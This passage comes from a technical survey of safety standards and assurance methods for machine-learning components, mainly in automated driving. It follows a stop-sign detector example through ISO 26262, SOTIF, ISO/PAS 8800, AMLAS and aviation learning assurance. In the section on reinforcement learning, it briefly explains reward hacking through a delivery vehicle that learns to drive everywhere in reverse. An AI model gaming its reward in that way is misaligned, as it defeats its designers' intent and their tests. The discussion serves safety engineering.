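| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
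| A specification, but people can't interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects stop signs has no complete specification, and people cannot easily interpret how it works. Its weighted shares of methods are therefore at most 26% for verification and 52% for testing. These shares do not measure how much each method contributes to safety.

### Later work and the third edition

Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, asked two functional safety experts how to adapt seven techniques that are highly recommended at ASIL D but need changes for machine learning. One of the seven is branch coverage, which measures how many of the branches in a program's code the tests have exercised. The experts thought existing tools could handle it, but Henriksson and colleagues consider the result irrelevant for a neural network. (A typical network performs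 nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so a single test can exercise most of the code.) They would rather know how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They also suggest placing requirements on the network's design and training instead of trying to understand its individual connections. These suggestions are sensible, although two interviews are weak evidence.

Other researchers have tried to fill gaps in the V-model for machine learning. *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) matched techniques from the machine-learning literature to the V-model's phases. *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) proposed adding new life-cycle phases and test methods to the standard. But in a presentation on assessing AI, the safety certification company exida (2025) still listed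 requirements tracing, code coverage analysis and unit testing among the techniques that don't apply directly to typical AI models.

The third edition may bring larger changes. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the plans at the start of the work were to adapt Part 6 to machine learning, add guidelines on training data, and align the standard with ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083. The drafts have already changed the structure somewhat. Part 3 has been renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

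The second working draft of Part 9, as ISO describes it, still excludes nominal performance from its scope. Salay and colleagues had recommended a broader definition of hazard that would include harm from how people and automation interact when nothing has malfunctioned. The industry has so far addressed hazards without a fault in ISO 21448 and given detailed guidance on learned components in ISO/PAS 8800.

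### Why learned systems still need fault-based safety

Fault-based methods remain necessary because a trained model still runs on ordinary hardware and code. The model's weights are numbers stored in memory, and if a hardware fault alters some of them, a well-trained detector may stop recognising stop signs. Salay and colleagues treat a random change to a connection in a neural network as a conventional fault in the software that runs it. Engineers can use fault injection, an established technique, to test the effects by deliberately breaking connections or changing weights.

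The standard's coding rules are still useful here. A rule that programmers must give every variable a starting value is irrelevant to the trained weights, but it matters for the program that loads the weights and feeds them images. Ward also stresses "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one part of the software must not spread to another. On a central computer, for example, a crashing video app must not delay the stop-sign detector.

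This work is more important when a car has no driver. A driver-assistance system can often respond to a fault by switching itself off and handing back control, but a driverless car has nobody to hand control to. UL argues that autonomous vehicles need enough redundancy, typically independent hardware, to continue full operation after a fault.

Good hardware and code can't make up for a poorly trained detector. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) makes acceptable safety depend on controlling both the risk from failures and the risk from insufficient specification or performance.

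## Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously even though every part works as built. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in what engineers specified a system to do or in what the system is able to do. A functional insufficiency may have no effect for years, until the car encounters a triggering condition, a circumstance in which the shortcoming causes hazardous behaviour.

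### From a triggering condition to harm

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) traces the causes of a hazard using the example of a car that meets an unfamiliar kind of road sign ordering drivers to stop. The sign is the triggering condition. The detector has a functional insufficiency because its training data included nothing similar, so it fails to recognise the sign and the car drives on. A perception error is hazardous only if it changes what the car does. If the detector mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops and nobody is in danger.

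ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that engineers specified the wrong behaviour or left something out. A performance insufficiency means that the technology cannot do what they specified. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a truck that has plates of ice on its roof. An automated car behind the truck can barely detect the ice, so it follows too closely. This is a performance insufficiency, and better sensors would help with it. When the ice falls, the car carries out its evasive manoeuvre as specified and swerves towards a vehicle in the next lane. This is an insufficiency of specification, which better sensors would not fix.

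The two kinds are harder to separate in a learned component. If a detector reacts to a photograph of a stop sign, it may have failed to learn the difference between a sign and a picture of one. Or the engineers may have told the image labellers to mark "every stop sign" without saying whether pictures count. This is another example of the semantic gap, which ISO partly obscures by defining the "intended" functionality as the specified functionality. Putze and colleagues object that what society wants, what engineers intend and what they write down can all differ.

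They also found a circular definition. ISO defines both triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to "hazardous behaviour", a term that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines. To fix this, they take a hazard to be a potential source of harm and define hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Engineers need an agreed definition to measure how often a car behaves hazardously.

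### Which hazards need further work

ISO 21448 borrows severity and controllability from ISO 26262 but does not combine them into an integrity level. Engineers only ask whether an event could cause harm and whether the people involved could generally control it. If harm is possible and control is not assured, they must set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk they agree to tolerate. They do not consider exposure at this stage. Putze and colleagues consider this a step backwards from ISO 26262 and complain that ISO gives no reason for it. One advantage is that engineers can't dismiss a dangerous situation early on because it seems rare.

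The two standards can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same function. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, drivers may let go when the car still needs them to steer. Under ISO 26262, the researchers gave this hazard the lowest rating, QM, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they found that it could cause severe injuries that drivers could not always prevent, so it needed an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, warn that developers often treat a QM rating as proof that a component does not affect safety.

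ISO suggests several principles for setting an acceptance criterion. One requires the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, and another requires its safety benefits to outweigh any new risks. A third requires developers to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. A fourth compares the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. ISO also allows qualitative criteria, so none of these principles has to be expressed as a number.

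### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose an insurance company puts up roadside posters with a life-size photograph of a stop sign. The detector reports a real sign and the car brakes hard on an open road, where the driver behind isn't expecting it. Until one of the engineers thinks of such posters, the scenario is in area 3.

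Then a test car brakes in front of one of these posters, and the scenario moves to area 2. The engineers look for the triggering condition, which might be any picture of a sign, or only a life-size one at the usual height. To fix the problem, they could add posters to the training data with the label "not a sign", compare each detection with a map, or use lidar to check whether the octagon is a separate object or part of a larger flat surface. They then test the changed car with many posters, in different light and at different distances. If the remaining risk meets the acceptance criterion, the scenario moves to area 1 as known and safe.

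The repair can create new hazards. A detector that has learned to ignore octagons on posters may also ignore a real stop sign in front of a billboard. The engineers have to test for that too, which they can do only if they anticipate it.

### The rate of harm

For a single triggering condition, the rate of harm is a product of three factors:

rate of harm = rate of the condition × P(hazardous behaviour | condition) × P(harm | hazardous behaviour, condition)

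The vertical bar means "given". The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic for the poster.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| How often the car passes such a poster | Once in 50,000 km | Once in 50,000 km |
| Chance that it brakes for the poster | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the braking injures someone | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| **Resulting rate of injury** | **One in 25 million km** | **One in 2.5 billion km** |

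Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one injury from needless braking in 100 million km. The original car causes four times that many. The repaired car meets the criterion, but the poster still accounts for 4% of the allowance, and 25 equally harmful conditions would use up all of it. Engineers can also divide the allowance among scenarios in advance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) does this by limiting the probability of hazardous behaviour in each set of scenarios, taking into account how often the car is exposed to them.

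An annex to ISO 21448 gives a similar formula, which multiplies the rate of hazardous behaviour by a series of probabilities. Putze and colleagues found three problems with it. First, some of the probabilities omit conditions they depend on. For example, the chance of severe harm should depend on what the car did as well as on whether anyone could control the event. Second, the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. Third, it takes the probabilities from field data as though they were independent of the car, when even the car's choice of route can change them.

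Their correction adds up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that leads to harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The result is an upper limit because the sum counts harm more than once when combinations overlap. But the limit is valid only if harm never arises outside these combinations, an assumption that Putze and colleagues state. The sum covers area 2 and leaves out area 3. Before anyone noticed the posters, they would have added nothing to the calculated risk, even though the car was braking for one in ten of them.

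### Writing down the operating domain

Developers can look for triggering conditions by working through the operational design domain (ODD) systematically. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common hierarchy for describing the ODD. The top level separates scenery, such as road types and junctions, from environmental conditions, such as weather and light, and from moving elements, such as other traffic. Each branch divides further. Weather, for example, includes rainfall, which is then given a permitted range. ASAM, which develops data format standards for the car industry, develops OpenODD, a format that lets software read such a description. A test tool can then check whether a scenario falls inside the ODD.

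A list of permitted operating conditions specifies where the car may drive, but not how the conditions affect it. An entry that permits moderate rain does not describe how rain lengthens the braking distance, puts drops on the camera lens and leads pedestrians to hide their faces under umbrellas. It also does not cover how these effects can combine, so that the car detects a pedestrian later and needs more room to stop.

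Adding detail to an ODD helps only up to a point. Abrecht and colleagues argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description, because the possible combinations become practically infinite at the level of colours, textures and pixels. They recommend using it to plan data collection. Engineers who record in many real places and conditions will also capture details that nobody thought to specify, perhaps including a poster with a stop sign on it.

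### Adding causes to the list

Several methods are meant to connect the attributes of an ODD with the car's behaviour. SOCA, which Bosch engineers published in 2020, simplifies the road layout into a graph of zones and tabulates which combinations of conditions call for which behaviour. This makes omissions easier to spot, because an empty cell is more obvious than a missing sentence in a document. But the table contains no probabilities, and it covers only combinations of the conditions that the analysts chose.

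Bayesian networks supply the probabilities. Each factor is a node, and arrows connect it to the factors that depend on it. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) argues that the arrows should run from cause to effect, and gives an invented example of what can go wrong otherwise. Engineers are considering software that brightens camera images before a detector sees them. In their data, the detector misses fewer objects in bright images. But most bright images come from sunny days, when rain and snow aren't obscuring the objects.

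To separate the two effects, Gansch and colleagues calculate what would happen if someone set the brightness and left the weather as it was:

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | bright, weather)

The "do" marks a deliberate change, as opposed to an observation. With their probabilities, the two calculations give different answers:

| Brightness | Missed objects in images that happen to have this brightness | Missed objects if every image had this brightness |
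|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Engineers who trusted the middle column would brighten the images, which in the example raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%. Shifting bright and dark images towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small, but brightening the images makes the car less safe even though the data seemed to support it.

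In a second invented example, two sensors back each other up. Occlusion, where objects are hidden from view, causes trouble for one sensor, and dense traffic causes trouble for the other. A fault tree, the usual diagram for tracing a failure back to its causes, treats the two conditions as independent, although vehicles in dense traffic cause occlusion. In the network, heavy occlusion makes a missed object about 4 times as likely as no occlusion, and dense traffic makes it about 10 times as likely as light traffic. Both together make it 32 times as likely. A test programme that varied one condition at a time would not find this combination.

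Learning the network's arrows from data is difficult because the number of possible networks grows so fast with the number of factors. Four factors allow 543 networks, and ten allow about four quintillion. For this reason, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) relies on expert opinion and the scenario factors in ISO 21448. Gansch and colleagues also prefer to get the structure from experts and the probabilities from data. They have not yet validated their approach with data from a real system.

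Structural causal world models are a more ambitious version of the same idea. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes a model that combines causes and probabilities with formal rules about when a system may operate, in a form that a machine can check. The model is meant to support hazard analysis, safety requirements and monitoring during use. Developers often use a different model for each of these tasks (Zou, 2026, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*), and the models may rest on different assumptions. An ordinary predictive model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know what happens to a particular car when visibility gets worse during a journey.

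Of these methods, structural causal world models are the most relevant to a cross-sector framework, because Zou and colleagues designed them to be independent of the application. However, they illustrate the method only with automated driving, so it is still untested in other sectors.

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) describes a limit that all these models share. Calibrating a model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match observed frequencies, cannot reveal a hazard that the model has no way to represent. If a network has nodes for weather, light and traffic but none for advertising, no amount of data about weather will reveal that the poster is a hazard.

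### Generating edge cases automatically

Engineers can also use software to propose scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that does this on a laptop. The system gives a language model the safety requirements and descriptions of the machine and its surroundings. The model writes a scenario, for instance by placing obstacles along a robot's route, and a second language model criticises it. The revised scenario runs in a simulator, which measures how well the machine performs. The system then either varies scenarios that caused problems or tries a different kind. Finally, it groups the results to identify weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.

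Hodge and colleagues report that this method found more edge cases and hazards in simulation than baseline methods did. It also has an advantage over random sampling, which mostly produces ordinary situations. A language model's training data describes many odd events, so the model may suggest one that the engineers would have missed, such as a stop sign on a poster.

The simulator is the greater limitation, because it can reveal the problem only if it renders the poster realistically enough to fool the detector as a real one would. The language model also works from the engineers' descriptions, so it may overlook the same things they did. Automated search is good at moving scenarios from area 3 to area 2, but it does not measure what remains in area 3.

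### The size of the unknown area

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, but its method for doing so fails in an open world. Suppose two teams have each found and repaired 200 triggering conditions. One may have 5 left to find and the other 5,000, and their lists would not show the difference. A team that finds new conditions less often may be running out of them or just searching the same places again.

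Statisticians can estimate how much of a population they have not yet seen, but they need random samples from a population that stays the same. Test drives rarely satisfy the first condition, because engineers choose the routes, the seasons and the cities. Abrecht and colleagues add that some events are so rare that they barely appear in the data, yet so severe that they matter as much as common ones. (How many kilometres of testing it takes to support a claim about rare harm is a separate problem, and a large one.)

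The second condition fails because streets change. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets don't include. A detector trained on such data would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. But a scooter moves much faster than someone on foot, so a car that predicts the rider's motion at walking speed may be wrong about when the rider will reach the crossing. A crossing that the engineers had correctly placed in area 1 thus became hazardous without any change to the car, and it was in area 3 until somebody noticed.

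ISO requires monitoring in the field so that developers can check their estimates and identify new risks. This is necessary, but developers often learn about a hazard after cars on public roads have encountered it.

### What a narrow domain achieves

The simplest way to shrink the unknown area is to let the car do less. A car that drives itself only on motorways has no stop signs to obey, so its software can ignore any it detects, including those on posters. It also meets fewer pedestrians, no ordinary junctions and little oncoming traffic. Engineers can examine the remaining situations more thoroughly and need less varied training data.

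Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) reduces automation and can also make some hazards more common. Putze and colleagues point out that a car restricted to traffic jams, or to following another vehicle, is more likely to have a truck in front of it, so it spends more of its time exposed to falling ice. Engineers who narrow the ODD therefore have to recalculate the rates of the remaining hazards.

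Every restriction also requires a person or system to recognise where it applies. Abbaspour and colleagues studied a hands-off feature that was limited to suitable highways, and the hazard arose because perception software could mistake another road for a suitable highway. To reduce this risk, they recommend switching the feature on only when several different sensors agree, which means it will sometimes stay off on a suitable highway.

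An ODD describes operating conditions but does not enforce them. Specifying that a car is for motorways does not keep a lost cyclist or a falling ladder out of its way. A narrow ODD is therefore most effective where the operator controls the site and can ban posters, scooters and visitors on foot. Even there, the list of hazards can be long. *AV-SLAF* identified 84 pairs of performance limitations and triggering conditions in a case study of autonomous port vehicles.

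## From a vehicle requirement to a trained model

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the work between a safety requirement on a vehicle and a trained model that helps meet it. Engineers write safety requirements for the learned component, choose a type of model, collect data, train the model and verify it. They then install it in the vehicle and check that the vehicle meets its original requirement. If they find a weakness they can't remove, they report it and the conditions in which it appears to the team responsible for the whole vehicle. That team may add a sensor or keep the vehicle from driving in those conditions.

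Hawkins takes the stop-sign detector through one pass of this life cycle. A real project would need many.

### From missed signs to video frames

The process starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no value and leaves it to the vehicle's safety analysis under ISO 26262. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same detector as its example and suggests a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Engineers divide the permitted misses by the number of stop signs the car will meet to get the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and may miss one sign in 50,000 miles. It meets 10,000 signs in that distance, so the permitted chance is 1 in 10,000.

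The detector gets more than one chance to find each sign, because the sign appears in many video frames as the car approaches. The decision software can wait for several detections before it brakes, as long as the car still has room to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs 67 metres to stop. If the detector starts to find signs at 80 metres, the software has 13 metres, or about two-thirds of a second, to decide whether to brake. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop, so detecting the sign at 80 metres is too late.

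From considerations like these, Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report one in less than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The limit on false detections shows how easily a requirement can be misworded. In Hawkins's version, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, that allows false signs in almost every frame. Paterson and colleagues word the requirement more clearly, with the 1% limit.

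| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Missed signs per 1,000 miles | A decision about acceptable risk |
| 80 metres | Derived from an assumed top speed and worst-case braking |
| 95% of frames | Derived from the permitted misses, the frame rate and the rule that the decision software follows |
| Under 1% false detections | Derived from assumptions about the surroundings and the car's other information, such as its GPS position |
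| 1.2 metres | Derived from assumptions about road layouts and the direction signs face |

Hawkins names these inputs but doesn't give their values or show the calculations. Another team could follow the same steps but couldn't check the 95% figure or work out how it should change for a faster car.

### When frames fail together

The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the detector's mistakes are independent from one frame to the next. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, so that the software gets six frames before it has to brake, and suppose it brakes if the detector finds the sign in at least three of them. If each frame has its own independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign altogether is the chance of two or fewer detections:

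P(missed sign) = 0.05⁶ + 6 × 0.95 × 0.05⁵ + 15 × 0.95² × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000086

That is about 1 in 11,600, which meets the invented target of 1 in 10,000. But frames of the same sign are similar, so if a branch hides half the sign or the sun is behind it, the detector may fail in every frame. The table shows three detectors that each find signs in 95% of frames.

| How the misses are spread | Signs missed | Average distance between missed signs |
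|---|---|---|
| Independently over all frames | 1 in 11,600 | 58,000 miles |
| 1 sign in 100 is never found; the rest are found in 96% of frames | 1 in 100 | 500 miles |
| 1 sign in 20 is never found; the rest are always found | 1 in 20 | 100 miles |

A car whose detector achieves the same percentage of frames could therefore be acceptable or could run a stop sign every 100 miles. Real detectors are probably somewhere in between, and engineers can only find out where by counting missed signs as well as missed frames. Paterson and colleagues require detection of "any stop sign" in 95% of frames, which could mean 95% for each sign separately. This reading would rule out the detectors in the second and third rows, but only if engineers also tested each sign separately.

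Engineers can make independence more plausible by using different kinds of sensor. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) assumes independence in a first analysis of a camera, a lidar and a radar because they work differently. This reasoning doesn't apply to two frames that the same camera took a tenth of a second apart.

The average also includes frames taken at close range, where the sign is large but the car can no longer stop comfortably. Good results on those frames can keep the average high even when detection is poor at 80 metres, where it matters most.

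False detections cluster too. At ten frames a second, a 1% limit allows 360 false detections an hour. If these are scattered, the software can ignore nearly all of them. But if a poster causes a false detection in 60 frames in a row, the limit allows six such posters an hour.

### From frames to a score for the model

Developers need a measure that they can calculate on a set of labelled images. Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for object detectors. It combines precision (the share of reported signs that are real) with recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). A detection counts as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box well enough. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

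IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The model must reach an mAP of at least 0.90. Since this one score stands for three safety requirements, a gain in one can hide a loss in another. The developers therefore have to justify 0.90 by showing that a model that reaches that score also meets all three requirements.

This is especially difficult for position, because the detector draws a box in an image, while the requirement limits the error in distance on the road. Suppose the detector draws a box 5% too narrow and 5% too short around a sign 80 metres away. The overlap is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is very good. But a car that judged distance only from the sign's apparent size would place it about 84 metres away, an error more than three times the permitted 1.2 metres.

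Hawkins proposes to calculate distances from the images and show that an overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This is less useful than the converse, because safety depends on a model with a good enough score keeping its position errors within 1.2 metres. The sign at 80 metres is a counterexample to the converse unless the car has another way to measure distance.

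The model must also keep its score in difficult conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The list is only a simplified example, but the data and the tests have to cover it.

### Data requirements

The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a dataset life cycle with separate steps for verifying and validating the data. Engineers have to trace each data requirement to a safety requirement for the AI system and look for gaps in the data that could lead the model to violate a safety requirement.

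Hawkins groups the requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads, for a car that will drive in Britain.

| Requirement | What the check found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Images must resemble those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Accept |
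| All signs must be ones used on UK roads | Some are not | Remove them |
| Each box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | People drew the boxes by hand and could make mistakes | Train the labellers and check random samples |
| Every type of sign must have the same number of examples | Few wildlife warnings, too many speed limits | Merge the wildlife warnings into one type and drop some speed limits |
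| Every feasible combination of conditions must appear | Too few images with heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

These checks find real problems, and a team that skipped them would probably not notice the missing rain until much later. But they depend on somebody thinking of the right question. Removing German signs doesn't add any missing British ones. Germans also drive on the right, so most roadside signs will be on the opposite side of the image from where they would appear in Britain. None of the five requirements mentions this difference, unless the team reads it into the general requirement that images resemble those from the car.

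Covering every combination of conditions also requires many more images than it might seem. The six conditions have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 cases, more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, but many of the rest would have one example or none. Hawkins fills the gaps with mathematical models of fog and with generative AI for glare and rain, so the detector learns what heavy rain looks like partly from another learned model. People check random samples of the generated images.

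### Training and verification

The developers retrain a vision network already trained for an autonomous truck, which requires fewer resources than starting from scratch. They use a design called YOLO ("you only look once"), although Hawkins notes that such detectors are known to generalise poorly in open-world settings. The team trains many candidates and discards those that fail on the 20% of images set aside for internal tests. It then picks the remaining candidate with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and logs its reasons.

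A separate group then creates the verification data, so the developers can't tune the model to it. This group adds extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. It also makes the images gradually hazier until the model fails. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

That setting is a parameter of the image-processing software. Someone still has to work out what real-road visibility it corresponds to, and whether the car would do as well there as a competent human driver, which is the standard Hawkins sets for fog. If it would not, the vehicle team can forbid driving in thicker fog, and the car will then need a way to measure fog.

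The example ends with verification of the detector. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires engineers to validate the AI system inside the complete vehicle. This validation would show whether a score of 0.90 leads to an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles.

### AMLAS

The stop-sign example follows ISO/PAS 8800, but its method is close to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York developed for any sector. Each of the six AMLAS stages produces evidence and the part of the safety case that explains what the evidence supports.

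| Stage | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model, with a check that they preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; datasets for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a development log and internal test results |
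| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Results from the model in the complete system, and a log of its erroneous behaviour |

Paterson and colleagues provide a template argument for each stage, which developers fill in with the details of their own system. For stage 1, the top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. Developers must attach descriptions of the environment, the system and the component, so a reviewer can see what the claim depends on. The team reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

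AMLAS is one of the best starting points for a cross-sector framework because none of its stages is specific to driving. Developers supply the sector-specific details in their descriptions and requirements. A hospital using a model to read scans would balance missed tumours against false alarms at the same stage where a car maker balances missed road signs against needless braking.

But in an open world, those descriptions may be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues write that engineers can derive suitable behaviour only if the description of the operational design domain (ODD) is complete, and that researchers are still working out how to assure its completeness. AMLAS can make a missing condition easier for a reviewer to spot, but it has no step for finding conditions that nobody has thought of.

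### Reinforcement learning

AMLAS was written for supervised learning on fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, a system generates its own experience by acting and receiving rewards, so there is no dataset to inspect beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL, replacing the datasets of stage 3 with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. If training takes place in a simulator, the four data properties apply to the simulator, which must, for instance, reproduce real dynamics accurately and cover the operating environment.

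Developers also have to record the reward function, the formula that scores the system's actions. A system can learn to score well in ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could endanger its cargo. Tests that measure only reward would not detect this.

The case study is a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses reward for entering an unsafe zone or hitting the obstacle. The verification team tested it from random starting points and then from points close to the obstacle.

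| | Required | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general test but failed two of the three requirements near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should go back to stage 3 and revise the plans. This is a good reason to run targeted tests, since the vehicle would have gone on to deployment if it had been tested only from random starts.

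The general pass is also weaker than it looks. The vehicle must spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones on a trip, but the test reports an average over many trips. An average of 15.51 could include many trips well over 20. As with the video frames, the measurement combines all the cases even though the requirement applies to each one.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aircraft software has to pass "development assurance", in which engineers trace code back to requirements and show that they have found and corrected their errors. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation standard, explains that this fails for a trained model because a machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the aircraft needs. EASA (2026) likewise told a conference of aviation authorities that it may be difficult to describe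 a trained model's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

EASA's replacement is "learning assurance". In its 2024 concept paper, EASA defines this as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data not used in training, and be robust to variation in its inputs.

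The steps form a W, which runs alongside the V-model for the rest of the aircraft. On the first downstroke, engineers write requirements for the learned component and prepare the data. They then train the model and verify it on the upstroke. On the second downstroke, they convert the model into a version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and on the second upstroke they verify that version and check the results against the requirements. The middle peak separates the two verifications, which is useful because a model can behave differently after conversion.

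EASA also distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system operates from those the learned component must handle, and it uses the term ODD only for the latter. The component's range can be wider. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) explains that training beyond the operating limits can improve performance near those limits. For example, developers might train a landing camera on thicker fog than the aircraft is allowed to land in.

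According to the same article, de Grancey, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024) consider the general process sound but object that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment, and others not at all.

One of the more difficult objectives concerns generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do in use than on its training data. Learning theory provides a simple one. If training could produce any of N models and the m training examples are independent samples of the conditions of use, then with probability 1 − δ:

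error in use ≤ error in training + √[ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

A small network might have a million weights, each stored in 32 bits. N is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and ln N is about 22 million. With 52,000 images, the added term comes to about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Researchers have tighter bounds, but these also need assumptions about how the data relates to the conditions of use, and in an open world nobody knows that relationship. EASA's research project on approving machine learning ran into a similar problem. According to *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, the project found that engineers need to know the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena involved to judge whether data is complete.

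EASA accepts that developers may not be able to satisfy every objective and asks them to deal with the remaining risk by other means. It also limits what it will approve. At first, it planned to accept supervised learning only below aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, and unsupervised learning only at the lower level D. SAE International and EUROCAE also accept supervised learning only at level C and below, and they exclude unsupervised learning altogether.

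For now, aviation deals with objectives that nobody can verify by keeping learned components out of the most dangerous jobs. Makers of driverless cars can't easily do the same. Missing a stop sign gets the highest risk rating under ISO 26262, and detecting signs is one of the jobs for which they most need machine learning.

### Why the battery is easier

The battery-charge estimator also has a learned component, but the standards fit it much better. Skoglund and colleagues divide the work between a neural network and a conventional monitor that guards against overheating. ISO 26262 already covers the monitor, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network's data and training. If the monitor can catch every dangerous failure, the network doesn't need a high integrity level. Otherwise, the network needs its own safety requirements.

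The estimator acts as a sensor, so the engineers can also use ISO 26262's list of typical sensor failures: a signal can go out of range, be off by a constant amount, stick at one value or oscillate. Skoglund and colleagues assign each failure to the monitor, the network or both, and choose test methods to match.

Their stuck-bit test was nearly exhaustive. Each of the three input signals is a 64-bit number, and they tested every bit except the first two stuck at 0 and at 1, which makes 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 faults. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. One voltage bit stuck at 1 had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%. They traced this to the scaled voltage dropping below 0.5 at that point, when the bit should have changed from 1 to 0.

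The case study doesn't prove that the estimator is safe. The team trained the network only on data from discharging batteries and hasn't yet evaluated the monitor. But engineers know how to fill both gaps, by collecting charging data and testing the monitor against a known temperature limit.

### Splitting the risk target

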